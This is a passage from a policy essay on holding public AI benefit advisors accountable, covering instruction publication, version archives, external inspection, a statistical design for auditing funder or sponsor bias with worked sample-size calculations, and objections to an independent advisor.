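| Old versions kept for inspection | What the advisor would have told a claimant last March | Little, if the documents and settings survive too | Anyone who keeps an open-weight model; few keep the whole service |
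| Outside testers with access | Which part of the system causes a bias | Whatever they don't think to ask | Canada's auditor general has tested a chatbot, but only with six questions |

xAI began posting Grok's instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication would expose a repeat of that, so long as the company posts what it really runs. An auditor with access could check.

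In 2022, ACUS recommended a searchable public archive of updates. It also suggested publishing every question and answer, but only for tools with programmed responses. A chatbot that composes its answers has no fixed list to publish, but its operator could ask it the same 500 questions every night and publish any answer whose substance had changed, with the reason. With such a log, the public could have checked whether America.gov's answers about the 2020 election changed on a particular day.

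Keeping an old version of the advisor means keeping its model, instructions, documents and search settings together. An operator that rents the model can't keep it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, but it hasn't promised to let outsiders test them.

Under the North Carolina General Assembly's bill, companies running chatbots that deal substantially with health would need a licence, professional liability insurance, a yearly outside audit and controlled trials, including comparisons with human experts. The bill would also give inspectors the most access, letting state officials examine the code, the models and how the company updates them. The results would go to the state's justice department, which makes sense for a company, but a public advisor needs an inspector from outside the executive, such as an auditor who reports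 to the legislature.

### An audit for funder bias

An auditor can test a public AI advisor for bias without reading its instructions. The test compares the advisor's accuracy on questions whose correct answer costs the government money with its accuracy on matched questions whose correct answer doesn't. The easiest way to match questions is to keep the rule and change the facts. For example, if a benefit has a savings limit of $2,000, the auditor can invent one claimant with $1,900 and another with $2,100, and ask whether each qualifies. If both meet every other condition, only the first qualifies, and the two questions are equally hard.

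An audit can test the advisor on claimants' questions where the correct answer is yes and on others where it is no. An advisor that leaned towards the government would make more mistakes on the first group, and one that always said no would get every question in that group wrong and every question in the second right. An advisor that flattered claimants would get the first group right and the second wrong, so the audit can catch that too.

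The auditor must ask enough questions to tell a bias from chance. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size. To tell 85 percent accuracy from 90 percent,

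n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

If the advisor then got 578 of the 680 costly questions right and 612 of the 680 others, the gap would be 5 percentage points, give or take about 3.5. With only 200 questions in each group, the auditor would detect a real gap of that size only about a third of the time. Matching the questions closely in pairs can reduce the number needed. If the advisor got one question right and the other wrong in only a tenth of the pairs, about 310 pairs would be enough.

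An auditor with access to the system could find the source of the gap. Suppose the model alone shows no gap, the model with the agency's documents shows a 4-point gap, and the full service with its instructions shows a 5-point gap. The documents would then account for most of the gap. The auditor should use new questions each time and ask them from ordinary accounts, so that the operator can't prepare the answers. Four audits a year of a fair advisor would produce at least one false alarm in about 19 percent of years, so the auditor should repeat the test after a single bad result before blaming anyone.

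The same design works on a commercial advisor. The auditor writes matched pairs of questions, in which the best answer to one earns a sponsor nothing and the best answer to the other is the sponsor's product. In a pair about flights, the sponsored airline would have the higher fare in one question and the lower fare in the other, and a loyal advisor would recommend the cheaper flight equally often in both. For the man's decision, the auditor could describe one case in which he should appeal and another in which a new application would be better, and check whether a chatbot carrying a claims company's advertisements did worse on the first. A regulator would have to make companies disclose their sponsors so that auditors know which questions to write.

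### Objections to an independent advisor

An advisor independent of ministers may end up serving its own staff. Staff who believe that every refusal is unjust might write instructions that encourage hopeless appeals. Lange's duty of good faith covers this, because a trustee who invests according to her own ideology is in breach even if the investments do well. The bias would also show up in the audit as a run of mistakes in the claimants' favour. But staff could still make the service dull, slow or convenient for themselves without the audit finding any bias. Competition from commercial advisors is probably the best remedy for that.

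Notice periods, reviews and logs would also slow the service down, and a late correction can cause someone to miss a deadline. The rules should therefore depend on the kind of change. Staff should be able to correct a wrong date within the hour and log it afterwards, but a change that makes the advisor less likely to recommend an appeal should wait for tests. It will sometimes be hard to tell a correction from a change that needs testing, and an operator in a hurry will be tempted to call everything a correction.

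The danger that one mistake will reach everyone is more serious. If 1,000 people a day asked about an appeal deadline and the advisor had it wrong for a month, about 30,000 would get the wrong date. A public body can recall bad advice as a manufacturer recalls a faulty car. Each user's written record would carry the advisor's version number, and the body would announce which versions had given wrong answers on which subjects. People could check their own records, so the body wouldn't need to keep their names. A remedy like Germany's could then restore what they had lost. Many people would never see the announcement, so the body should also offer to keep an address for anyone who wants a warning.

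Charities have reason to fear that a legislature will use a free chatbot as an excuse to stop paying for human advisers. ACUS says automated tools should not displace other ways of finding out about the law, but its recommendations are not binding. The law creating the advisor could reserve a share of its budget for referrals to charities and legal aid offices, which would make them part of the service, but the legislature could still cut their other grants. If it did, the man with the bad back would get an instant answer about his appeal but have nobody to go with him to the hearing.
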